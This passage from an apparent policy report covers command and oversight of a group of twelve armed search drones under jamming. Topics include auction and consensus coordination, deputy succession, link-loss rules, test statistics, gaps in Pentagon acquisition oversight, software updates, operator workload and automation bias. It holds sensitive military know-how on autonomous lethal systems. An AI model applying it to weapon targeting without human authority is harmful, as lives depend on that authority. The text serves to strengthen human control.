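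A fibre-optic cable avoids jamming, but it can snag or break. The Institute for the Study of War cites reports that Russian developers have made cable-guided drones that also relay signals for other drones, extending their range to as much as 60 kilometres.

With local links, the aircraft can divide up work by auction. Each one calculates how much extra flying a job would require and sends the figure to the others, and the aircraft with the lowest figure takes the job. Suppose aircraft 9 crashes at minute 30 with 7.7 square kilometres unsearched, or about 26 minutes of flying. Its neighbours, aircraft 8 and 10, have only four minutes each to spare. Aircraft 8 would need one minute for travel and aircraft 10 would need three, so together they could search for four minutes and cover 1.2 square kilometres. The auction can't get the rest searched, but it can use the commander's preferences to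 put woods and farm buildings first.

Auctions work with poor communications because the resulting mistakes usually waste only a few minutes. If aircraft 8 and 10 cannot hear each other, both may search the same wood. They may also hold an auction because aircraft 9 has gone silent, although it is still flying behind a hill. Faults in the bidding can do more damage. An aircraft that wrongly bids zero for every job will win them all and perhaps finish none, so the others should reopen the auction if it reports no progress.

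For decisions that must not happen twice, the aircraft can use consensus, which requires a majority to agree first. This prevents separated groups from making conflicting decisions, but it can also leave every group unable to decide. With twelve aircraft, a majority is seven. If a ridge splits them into groups of seven and five, only the larger group can decide, and if it splits them six and six, neither group can.

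The vote may take longer than the attack, so a rule that needs no messages is more practical for attacks. For example, planners can allow only the aircraft whose sector contains the launcher to fire. They have to leave a strip between the sectors where neither aircraft may attack, because the two aircraft's estimates of position could put the same launcher on different sides of the line.

A vote also can't replace a permission, because aircraft with the same recognition software are likely to agree on the same mistakes.

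### If the commander is killed or cut off

Hepworth and colleagues list the death of a leader and the isolation of a subordinate among the pressures that war puts on a command structure. Human units prepare for both by naming a second in command. Brigadier General David Kumashiro of the US Air Force said at a symposium, covered by the defence news site C4ISRNET in 2019, that "when we are disconnected from the hive, those authorities need to be understood".

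The order for the search mission should name a deputy, and the aircraft need the deputy's public key before take-off. The deputy also needs a copy of every permission in force. Without that copy, he could become responsible for six possible attacks without knowing that anybody had allowed them.

A deputy who loses contact with the commander may not be able to tell whether she is dead or her communications are jammed. If he takes over after ten minutes of silence, she may still be alive and sending orders by another route. The staff can number each period of command, so that the deputy's orders carry a higher number than hers and take precedence. Until a higher headquarters confirms that he is in charge, he should be able to hold or narrow a permission but not widen one, so that the worst result if the commander is alive is a missed attack.

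None of the aircraft should inherit her authority. One of them can act as a "leader" that runs the auctions or passes on messages, but it can only share out work that people have already authorised.

### A link-loss plan for the twelve aircraft

The staff load the following plan before take-off. After two seconds without a heartbeat signal, no aircraft may carry out an attack that relies on an operator to approve or veto it. After thirty seconds, every aircraft treats the link as lost and continues to search within its sector. Only aircraft with a valid permission may then attack. Every ten minutes, one aircraft climbs briefly to listen for orders and passes on what it hears. At minute 60, they all fly home by a route that avoids the operators' position.

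The commander's renewal at minute 25 is again order 2, and the link fails at minute 26. But suppose the jamming is weaker in the south, so a climbing aircraft there can sometimes receive messages from headquarters.

| Minute | What happens | What the aircraft do |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Aircraft 9 crashes | Aircraft 8 and 10 divide the most important part of its sector |
| 36 | Buses enter the northern half, and the commander sends order 3, a hold | Nobody receives it |
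| 38 | Aircraft 7 climbs and hears order 3 | It relays the order to aircraft 1 and 3, which stop attacking |
| 40 | Shelling destroys the commander's post | They continue under the orders they have |
| 42 | Aircraft 2 comes within range of aircraft 3 | It receives order 3 and stops attacking |
| 45 | Order 2 expires | Any aircraft that missed the hold also stops attacking |
| 50 | The deputy takes over after ten minutes of silence | They accept his orders if they can hear him |

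Without the relay, aircraft 1, 2 and 3 could each have fired near the buses for nine minutes, or 27 aircraft-minutes in total. The relay cuts the total to ten. Aircraft 2 accounts for six of those ten, because between minutes 38 and 42 it is still using an old permission and has not received the update that its neighbours have. The staff could shorten the gap by having an aircraft climb every five minutes, but each climb interrupts the search and gives the enemy another chance to find the aircraft.

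## Testing before release and after each update

The link-loss plan sets out what the twelve aircraft should do when jamming starts, but nobody has yet shown that they will do it. Once the link is lost, an operator can no longer correct a mistake in flight, so the commander depends on evidence gathered before take-off.

Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, made a similar point at a conference in May 2026, saying that whoever threw the first stone from a sling had to be confident of where it would go (White and Schogol, 2026, *AI in special operations will always have ‘a human in the loop’*). According to Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’* (2026), he also said that very few systems in battle, if any, use "true AI at the edge". That depends on what counts as true AI, since Ukrainian drones already track targets with onboard software.

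Under Bradley's demanding standard, the person who decides to use lethal force must trust that the weapon will deliver it within the law of armed conflict. He proposed no new test for establishing that trust, but said that current trials and standards would remain critical and that his command tests its AI tools before deploying them. He also promised that a human would always be in the loop. An aircraft that attacks on permission given twenty minutes earlier meets that promise only if "in the loop" is interpreted loosely.

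### What the tests have to show

The commander needs evidence of four things, and each calls for a different test.

| The aircraft should | Test | Result that should stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the intent | It finds a launcher during jamming and must leave part of its sector unsearched to report it in time | It stores the sighting and keeps searching |
| Respect the limits | Its target is 500 metres inside the boundary, and its position could be wrong by 800 metres | It sends a release signal to the missile |
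| Behave as planned without a link | Testers cut the link while an operator still has time to veto an attack | It completes the attack |
| Report its own uncertainty | Testers show it decoys and vehicles missing from its training images | It gives wrong labels with 95% confidence |

The last test is the easiest to get wrong. Recognition software is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. For example, about 95 of every 100 labels with 95% confidence should be correct. But the match depends on the mix of vehicles. In the earlier example, about half the "launcher" labels were wrong because lorries far outnumbered launchers. If testers showed the same software 1,000 of each, it would produce 900 correct "launcher" labels and 10 wrong ones, so about 99% would be right. Testers therefore need a realistic mix of vehicles as well as a large number.

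### From simulation to rehearsal

Simulation comes first because it is cheap and nobody gets hurt. The staff can start the jamming at every minute of the hour and try twelve different durations, which makes 720 runs. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, acknowledges that live tests could never cover every combat scenario. The office wants testers to keep comparing simulated predictions with physical results. If the link fails six kilometres from a jammer in the simulator but nine kilometres away in a live test, the staff have to correct the simulator and repeat the runs.

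DOT&E also recommends the statistical design of experiments, in which testers vary several conditions at once in a planned pattern. For example, light, weather, jamming strength, traffic and decoy quality, with three settings each, give 243 combinations. Testers can estimate the main effect of each condition from 27 carefully chosen combinations. These may still miss a dangerous combination, such as a good decoy at dusk, so testers should add the cases that worry them most.

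Hardware tests run the aircraft's real computer on a bench and feed it simulated camera images and radio signals. They can expose faults that a simulator on an office computer would miss. For example, the onboard processor may overheat and analyse images too slowly, or a power cut may reset the counter that limits each aircraft to one attack. Engineers often compress a model to fit a small computer, so they need to test the compressed version that will fly.

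Field trials then add real weather and radios, and an opponent. The opposing team should be free to choose when to jam, build decoys and change its methods after watching each flight. If it has to follow a script, the trial mainly shows that the aircraft can handle the scripted tactics. The aircraft can carry no missiles while a recorder logs every release signal. Suitable sites are hard to find, and DOT&E reports gaps in the Pentagon's ability to test long-range, networked weapons on open-air ranges.

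The last stage is a rehearsal by the commanders who will sign the orders. In one useful exercise, testers describe twenty situations to a commander, ask her what the aircraft will do in each, and then run them. If she gets six wrong, she does not yet understand the system well enough to sign a permission for it, even if the aircraft behaved as designed every time. The rehearsal can also show whether two operators can cope with twelve aircraft. DOT&E wants testers to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration with well-designed surveys.

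The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, wants users involved throughout and recommended that test plans include agreements on how to collect their feedback. The Pentagon rejected outright only one of GAO's 13 recommendations on testing policy, which was that the Navy adopt such agreements. GAO also wants repeated testing with "digital twins", or detailed software copies of a system. As of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its policies by the end of the year.

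### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose an armed aircraft flies 300 jammed missions in trials and never breaks a limit. If the true chance of a failure on each mission is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is:

(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>

The chance of 300 trials without a failure is 5% when the failure rate, *p*, is about 1%. At any higher failure rate the chance is smaller, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this bound when there are no failures. The true rate may be much lower, but the trials alone don't establish that. A single failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

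The bound looks less comfortable for a group. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of the twelve aircraft fails during a mission is:

1 − 0.99<sup>12</sup> ≈ 11%

Over ten missions the chance rises to about 70%. The force would need about 3,600 clean trials to bring the upper bound down to 1% per mission. If each aircraft's flight counted as a trial, the whole group would have to fly 300 times instead of 25.

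The definition of a trial also matters. Even if the recognition software correctly labels all 300 lorries in a test, testers cannot rule out the 1% error rate that caused so many false labels in the search area.

Both calculations assume that failures are independent, which is doubtful for machines with the same software. Aircraft that fly together in trials face the same weather and jammer, so twelve flights may provide little more information than one. Repeating a simulated case adds even less if the software gives the same output every time. If the 300 trials were 30 situations run ten times each, the upper bound would be nearly 10%.

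Shared software also makes aircraft more likely to fail together on a mission. The table compares twelve aircraft that fail independently with twelve that always fail together. Each aircraft has a 1% failure rate.

| Chance on one mission | Independent failures | Completely shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| At least one aircraft fails | 11% | 1% |
| Two or more fail | 0.6% | 1% |
| All twelve fail | Practically zero | 1% |

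The average number of failures is the same in both columns. Sharing software makes a mission less likely to have any failures but much more likely to end in disaster. Real aircraft would fall between the two columns, because a cracked lens affects one aircraft while a decoy may fool them all.

The 1% figure is unreliable against an enemy because it applies to the conditions the testers chose, and an enemy who discovers a decoy that works will use it again. More trials under the same conditions would not help, so letting the opposing team invent new tricks may be more useful than flying another hundred tests.

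### A pathway without a gate for oversight

A programme office runs these tests only if someone requires them or thinks of them. The Pentagon buys most custom software through its Software Acquisition Pathway, whose rules cover a planning phase and an execution phase. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether the planning rules give an office enough guidance to buy AI.

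The study used Policy Scenario Analysis, which follows an invented case through real policy documents to find gaps before anyone encounters them in practice. Its main case, "Targeting AI", combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets. The system runs on local computers at the front, where connections are intermittent, and a human makes the final decision. The study also put a conventional flight-planning program through the same steps, which helps separate problems specific to AI from general vagueness in the rules.

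Lugo and Davis divided the planning into five episodes. They rated the guidance for each as "Explicit" if it gave the office something definite to do, "Partial" if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "Absent" if there was none.

| Episode | Rating for Targeting AI | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | No minimum requirements for the origin, labelling or versions of training data |
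| Testing | Explicit | Direct guidance, but only if the office also uses supplementary documents |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking data, model and deployed settings |
| Management after release | Partial | No clear triggers for retraining or renewed approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | No required document or review gate |

The Pentagon has many principles on human oversight, including accountability and the ability to disengage a system. But the pathway does not require an oversight plan, or a check that a person can override the system before the programme moves from planning to execution. An office with experienced staff may add such a check on its own, but another office may not think of it. The core rules were generally sufficient for the flight-planning program, whose users can check a route against known fuel, weight and weather.

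The gap matters more for Targeting AI than for an autonomous weapon, because a system that leaves the final decision to a person would not normally go through the senior review under Directive 3000.09. Lugo and Davis recommend a branch of the pathway for AI, with required content on oversight and on what triggers retraining, rollback and renewed approval.

The study is based on a careful reading of documents, not on observation of real programmes. One author did all the rating because he had the experience in defence acquisition, so nobody measured whether a second reader would agree. The study also covers only the planning phase, and an office might catch a missing override later. Still, anyone can check the central finding by looking for the required document.

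The study covers the rules as of November 2025, and they have since changed. A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires officials to verify performance benchmarks before deploying an AI capability and to monitor them continuously in operation, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). Continuous monitoring is impossible while an aircraft is jammed, so the force would have to check the aircraft's stored data after landing. The instruction also requires human approval when AI generates changes to safety-critical functions. Its record of models, versions and datasets covers AI used to write or test software, so it may not include the images used to train an aircraft's recognition model.

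### Who checks the tests

DOT&E exists so that someone other than the buyer judges whether a weapon works. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts that month, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 over the same fiscal year.

The remaining staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They feared that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, and that the armed services might use a faster acquisition route to avoid some tests. The cuts to their office may have influenced these views, but the staff also know the work first-hand.

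In an August letter, Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called the cuts reckless (Senator Warren's office, 2026). They wrote that posts fell from 126 to 30, but their starting figure is higher than the total in GAO's appendix, and they left out the partial recovery by January. Citing GAO, they added that only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the faster acquisition route were on the testing office's oversight list in February 2026. They also complained that all the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. The Pentagon says the cuts will save money, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Without the annual reports, outsiders are less likely to learn what a test found.

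The Pentagon also has too few specialists in responsible AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a division whose job includes rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible use had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Stricter testing rules would achieve little if staff had no time to read the results.

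### Updates on scattered devices

Test results apply to a particular combination of software version, settings and hardware. Any update may invalidate some of them, and how many depends on what changed.

| Change | Earlier results in doubt | Sensible minimum before release |
|---|---|---|
| New radio frequencies | Range and link-loss tests | Bench test and a few jammed flights |
| Recognition model retrained on new images | Accuracy, confidence scores and every decision that uses a label | All the old test images, new ones, and field trials with decoys |
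| New authority check | Every test of the limits | All tests of the limits again, on the bench and in flight |

Retraining is the hardest update to judge because it changes behaviour that nobody meant to change. A model that learns from winter images may become worse at recognising vehicles in summer. Its confidence threshold may also need resetting, as it may after a change of supplier. New images from the front may contain enemy decoys mislabelled as launchers. Lugo and Davis warn that an office without clear triggers for renewed approval may treat a material change to the model as an ordinary software update.

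Updates also reach aircraft at different times, because a force may have several sites, some with poor connections. It may then end up flying two versions together. Suppose the coordination software gives each job to the lowest bidder, but version 7 bids in metres of extra flying and version 8 bids in minutes. An aircraft with version 8 that bids 4 will beat a neighbour with version 7 that bids 900, even if the neighbour is closer. This can happen even if each version has passed all its own tests. The aircraft should therefore compare versions before take-off and fly together only if testers have tested that combination.

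One possible advantage of a mixed group is that a decoy may fool one version but not the other. But two versions trained on mostly the same images probably share most of their mistakes, so a force that wants this protection should design for it.

If an update goes wrong, the force needs to roll back to the previous version. Technicians have to restore the model, its thresholds and its other settings together, because an old model with new thresholds is a combination that nobody has tested. Lugo and Davis point out that without a record linking the model to its settings, a programme may be unable to return confidently to a known good configuration. The aircraft should also reject an old version unless an authorised person has signed the rollback. Otherwise, an enemy who captured a copy with a known flaw might be able to reinstall it.

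### Fast updates in an electronic war

Retesting takes time, and an enemy can change its jamming during the tests. In an invented example, a force flies ten search missions a day. New jamming has cut the share of missions that deliver timely sightings from 70% to 40%, and an update would restore it to 70%. The enemy will change its methods again in 40 days whatever the force does. Each day of testing loses three successful missions, so a 20-day retest loses 60 of the 120 that the update could have gained.

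For unarmed aircraft, a quick release is often better because a bad update mostly wastes flights. An armed aircraft with a rushed update could kill the driver of a lorry that the previous version would have recognised. The force can reduce this conflict between speed and testing by releasing changes separately. A radio fix could go out after two days of tests while the retrained recognition model waits for its field trials. If the force cannot separate the two changes, the authority check could allow the new version to search but block all its attacks until testing is complete.

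Suppose that on the evening before the search mission, nine of the twelve aircraft have version 8, which resists the latest jamming but includes a recognition model that has not finished its trials. The other three, at a site with no connection, still have version 7. Nobody has tested the two versions together. The commander could roll the nine back to version 7 and send all twelve, armed and fully tested, into jamming that they handle badly. Or she could send only the nine, with attacks disabled, but they could search at most 162 of the 200 square kilometres in an hour.

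## Supervising many machines at once

Suppose the commander chooses version 7 and sends all twelve aircraft, armed. Until the link fails at minute 26, her two operators can approve or refuse requests, watch for problems, reassign groups of aircraft, and stop them.

Requests can pile up when a human in the loop has to approve each one. Machines supervised by a human on the loop don't wait for approval, but the operator has to notice a problem in time to intervene. Ordering four aircraft to search a wood takes about as long as ordering one. Ordering all twelve to hold their fire is also quick, but to stop a single bad attack the operator first has to work out which aircraft is making it.

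### Fan-out

*Fan-out* is the number of machines that one person can effectively operate at once. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) proposed estimating it from two durations. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably after the operator turns to something else. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore acceptable performance.

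fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

With a neglect time of five minutes and an interaction time of one minute, the fan-out is six. After spending a minute on one aircraft, an operator has five minutes before it needs attention again, which is enough to deal with five others. Two operators could therefore handle all twelve aircraft, with no time to spare.

That answer assumes the operator works without a pause for the whole hour. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Each search aircraft takes up a sixth of an operator's time, so four keep the operator busy 67% of the time and five 83%.

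The formula also leaves out waiting. An aircraft may wait because the operator is dealing with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

They tested the idea in a simulator where one person supervised four uncrewed aircraft attacking air defences. The person replanned routes and gave the commands to arm and fire. Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out by up to 67%, mainly because operators had lost track of what was happening. The prediction still fell by 36% when the aircraft needed a person only for exceptions. The table applies these corrections, one at a time, to the search mission.

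| Assumption | Aircraft per operator |
|---|---|
| Original formula | 6 |
| Operator busy no more than 70% of the time | 4 |
| Supervision by exception, with the 36% cut | 3.8 |
| Each aircraft waits one minute on average | 3.5 |
| The full 67% cut | 2 |

The percentages come from a different task, so they show only how far the estimate could fall. Cummings and Mitchell treat even their corrected formula as an upper limit.

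Another weakness is that the formula treats the twelfth aircraft as no harder to supervise than the first. Olsen and Goodrich themselves warned that the effort per robot rises with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember what each one is doing. Neglect time isn't fixed either. An operator who distrusts the software will check it sooner, and a designer can lengthen the neglect time by making the robot slower. Five minutes may be reasonable while an aircraft flies its search lanes, but the operator can safely neglect it for only a few seconds when it is about to fire at a lorry.

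Average workload also hides peaks in demand. If all twelve aircraft ask for a decision within five minutes, the two operators have 600 seconds between them, or 50 seconds for each request. If each decision takes a minute, they would finish ten in that time and leave two aircraft waiting. If all twelve asked at the same moment, they would wait an average of two and a half minutes before an operator looked at their requests, and the last two would wait five. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from measurements of a single robot that ten robots would occupy one operator for between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task, but it cautions that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

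Experiments have not produced a single figure for how many robots one person can supervise. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, studied how many simulated robots a person could direct. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that performance in their search task levelled off at about eight robots, but its own experiments found no plateau in some tasks. The formula is probably most useful for deciding which fleet sizes to test. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone inspection, used it that way. In pilot trials, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and taking manual control of one took about 38 seconds, including five seconds to grasp its situation. The researchers then chose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for the main study.

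### Commanding groups: the OFFSET trials

An operator can supervise far more machines by giving orders to groups. A one-minute order to six aircraft works out at ten seconds per aircraft, and with a neglect time of five minutes the formula gives a fan-out of 31. This works only while the same order suits all six. Approving attacks takes as long as before, because the operator must check each reported "launcher" separately, as any of them may be a lorry.

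DARPA tried group command on a large scale in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme, which held its final field exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Two teams sent small drones and ground robots through a mock town to gather information and deal with simulated enemies.

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* The commander on their team, which Raytheon BBN led, wore a virtual-reality headset and ordered routines such as watching the outside of a building. Software could choose the vehicles for each routine. Adams told Oregon State University that the commander selects a play and makes minor adjustments to it, "like a quarterback would in the NFL". Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and speech, and an algorithm used them to estimate workload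 every five seconds. It classed 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, about 3%, as overload.

The overload was concentrated in a few difficult periods. On the day official visitors came to watch, the team launched as many vehicles as it could, and overload rose to 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes. The longest unbroken overload came a day later and lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds. The radio network had been failing for most of an hour, and the commander was trying to get orders through to just 30 simulated vehicles. The failing network caused more strain than a large swarm had.

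Choosing individual vehicles was also stressful. One commander felt "red lined" when unable to trust the software to allocate vehicles, because it assigned real and simulated drones to the same job. The commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew near the real ones.

The trial supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. Only two commanders took part, and both had helped develop the system since 2017. The count of 100 vehicles includes simulated ones and ones that were active at different times in a shift. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the team estimated visual workload with a model, although watching the display was a large part of the job. Most importantly for targeting, printed markers, which the onboard software could easily read, stood in for enemies and civilians, so nobody had to identify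 a target from an unclear image.

The other team, from Northrop Grumman, reported a larger number. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes one user controlling 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. A separate commander set the plan, a "health engineer" watched the network and diagnosed faults, and field staff recovered vehicles and prepared them to go out again. The team settled on these roles by finding out how much one person could do without becoming overloaded. The ratio of 174 vehicles to one user therefore leaves out the other people the swarm needed.

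### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, a contest for voice-controlled swarms, aims to give ordinary service members this kind of control. On 13 January, the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced up to $100 million in prizes for software that lets a commander direct a mixed fleet. Companies must pass each round of tests to enter the next. According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026), entries should be able to carry out orders such as holding position and saving battery unless a threat crosses a named line.

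Ten months later the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) quotes a Navy SEAL involved in the work, who said it was building capabilities that "cut operator workload". The announcement included no workload measurements, fleet sizes or error rates. The Pentagon says it will publish the results when the challenge ends, so no one can yet compare the entries with the OFFSET systems.

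In a separate experiment on 8 January, which Breaking Defense thought was related, a leader drone and three attack drones struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The narrator of a short video of the experiment said that the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit". But Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. If the narrator is right, the drones came much closer to being an autonomous weapon system under the US definition than Auterion's account suggests. The test involved only four drones and three mock tanks, so it provides little evidence about supervising a large fleet among civilian traffic.

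### Whether human approval catches errors

An operator who has time to review a request may still miss a mistake. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, could lead operators to approve requests without scrutinizing them.

In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people rely on AI advice, using 9,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined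 to trust it too much, while those who knew more were better at judging when to rely on it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The main analysis covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer if they had heard that the adviser was extensively tested, but hearing this made almost no difference to the civilians.

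Kahn and colleagues describe this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Earlier studies with military samples mostly concerned attitudes to AI. The result is encouraging, but it does not establish that military training caused the difference, because the cadets also knew more about AI and took the survey three years later, after chatbots had become common.

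Kahn and colleagues also tested for the opposite mistake, and report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably exaggerates their distrust, because it seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who had no reason to change it. The number of trials counted is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. For the same reason, the 8.3% figure may understate how often wrong advice replaced a right answer.

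Trusting a machine too little can be as deadly as trusting it too much. Overtrust played a part in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, but in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* rejected correct information from the ship's Aegis combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner. Training operators only to doubt the machine may replace errors of overtrust with errors of distrust.

In the earlier example, the recognition software produced eighteen "launcher" labels in an hour, nine of them wrong. If operators approved each wrong label 8.3% of the time, they would stop all but 0.75 of the nine wrong attacks on average. There would still be a 54% chance of at least one:

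1 − (1 − 0.083)<sup>9</sup> ≈ 54%

At the public's rate of 18.2%, the chance is 84%. These figures are only illustrative, because operators with six aircraft each and lives at stake may behave quite differently from cadets looking at one picture at a time. But they show that approval can prevent most errors and still leave a large risk over a whole mission.

Better software may also make operators less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen fifty correct labels in a row has little reason to check the next one closely.

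The West Point experiment did not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no alert appeared. These errors matter most for a human on the loop.

### Interface remedies

Designers can do several things to help operators make better use of their 50 seconds, though the evidence for most of them is thin.

**Showing uncertainty and alternatives.** The screen could show "launcher 70%, lorry with long load 25%" beside the picture instead of just "launcher". Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, who found that the most effective designs make people think critically about the AI's output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, so a percentage alone may not help much.

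A more promising design would ask the operator to label the picture before seeing the software's answer. Everyone in the West Point experiment did this, which may have kept the error rate down. Operators who see "launcher" from the start could do worse. The extra step takes time, so a force might reserve it for requests to attack. The cadets' response to information about testing also suggests adding a line on how the software performed in trials on similar vehicles.

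Software can rank machines' requests by stakes instead of order of arrival. In a first-come queue, a request to attack a launcher could wait five minutes behind five minor questions about routes. Ranked first, it would wait a minute at most. The queue could use the same categories as the approval rules, which already treat attacks differently from movements. But if the ranking depends on the recognition software, a lorry mislabelled "launcher preparing to fire" would also go to the top. An enemy with a few good decoys could then fill the queue with urgent false alarms and delay a request to break off a real attack. Requests to stop should therefore always come first.

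**Limiting the rate of requests.** The interface could give each operator no more than one request a minute and tell the other aircraft to hold. In the five-minute rush, ten aircraft would get a proper decision and two would wait, instead of all twelve getting a hurried one. Some launchers might escape as a result. *Reverse to Advance* proposes a similar approach, with staggered work and a queue for the remaining alerts, but did not measure the benefit. A force could also reduce the number of aircraft active at once. *From One to Many* (2024) found that people rated a task as harder and felt more agitated as the number of active robots rose. This suggests that pausing some of them would reduce strain, though it might not reduce mistakes.

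The two operators can also share the work. If each has six aircraft and all the requests come from the north, one operator has six minutes of work and the other has none. If they shared a queue, they would finish in three minutes. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019), a study with 28 participants and eight robots, concluded that some overlap in responsibility may work better than strict specialisation because it makes the team more flexible. But each operator may assume the other is handling a problem, so the screen should show who has taken each request, and either operator should be able to stop any aircraft.

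**Showing what changed during a gap in contact.** The Orchestrator guidance requires a realistic picture of communications, "preventing false assumptions of control". In one incident at OFFSET, the Raytheon team launched its vehicles on a very windy day while the commander's display was receiving no position data. Some of the older drones began falling out of the sky almost at once, but the commander could not start ordering the rest of that model home until about six minutes after launch.

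A display can at least show how old its information is. A search aircraft flying at 20 metres per second could be 2.4 kilometres away from the position it reported two minutes ago. The map could replace the aircraft's symbol with a circle that grows until the next report arrives. It should also mark which aircraft can still receive an order to stop.

Suppose the jamming ends at minute 50. The operators first need to know which aircraft attacked something, which still have a valid permission and which are missing. New sightings can follow, most recent first. The twelve aircraft have been out of contact for 24 minutes and together hold 288 minutes of video, which would take the two operators nearly two and a half hours to watch, so software has to select what they see. If it lists a strike as "launcher destroyed" without the picture, they may spend the last ten minutes of the mission unaware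 that the aircraft hit a lorry.

No published experiment seems to have tested ranked queues, rate limits or displays of this kind with military operators. A force could run one cheaply in a simulator by giving two operators the same hour of requests, with and without each feature, then counting the wrong approvals and missed launchers and measuring how long the operators take to notice a bad strike.

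## Recording decisions so that they can be reconstructed

When the jamming ends at minute 50, the two operators learn that aircraft 2 fired a missile at minute 40. The commander had sent a hold order at minute 36. Nobody was watching the aircraft, so the staff have to read its stored data to find out whether it received the order and fired anyway or never received it. A decision record consists of the stored inputs, software version, permissions, outputs and human actions from which someone can reconstruct a decision.

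### What the record holds

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) recommends recording the relevant state of the world at each decision point, the options the software considered, the option it chose and the observed result. For aircraft 2, the record could contain the following entries.

| Entry | Example at minute 40 | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Order and permission in force | Order 2, the renewal from minute 25; no order 3 received | Did the aircraft ignore the hold? |
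| Software and model version | Version 7, with a 95% confidence threshold | Which software should engineers test? |
| Sensor inputs | The camera images behind the label | Did the vehicle look like a lorry? |
| Candidate targets | Vehicle A: launcher 96%; vehicle B: lorry 91% | What else could it have attacked? |
| Rules applied | Area, time, confidence and number of attacks all passed | Did the authority check work? |
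| Human actions | None received since minute 26 | Could anyone have stopped it? |
| Clock and position | 40:00, with the possible error in time and place | Was it inside its limits? |
| Result | Missile released; impact filmed from the aircraft | What did it hit? |

The aircraft should also record the attacks it decides against. Otherwise an analyst could count the wrong attacks but not work out how often the software is right.

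Fixed fields make the record much easier to search. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a recorder for software agents that records eight fields, from the proposed action to its effects. When they looked up rule checks, every result from a structured query was relevant, compared with about 1 in 77 from a plain text search.

An aircraft does not need to carry all of the evidence. *Accountability Capture* (2025) distinguishes records from a system, which describe how it ran, from records about it, which cover how people built and deployed it. Test reports and training data can stay at headquarters if each aircraft records exactly which model it was running. The force also needs access to those reports and data. Wei and Shu warn that a customer that sees only the supplier's documentation may be unable to reconstruct why a model refused a request.

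### Events, authority and reasons

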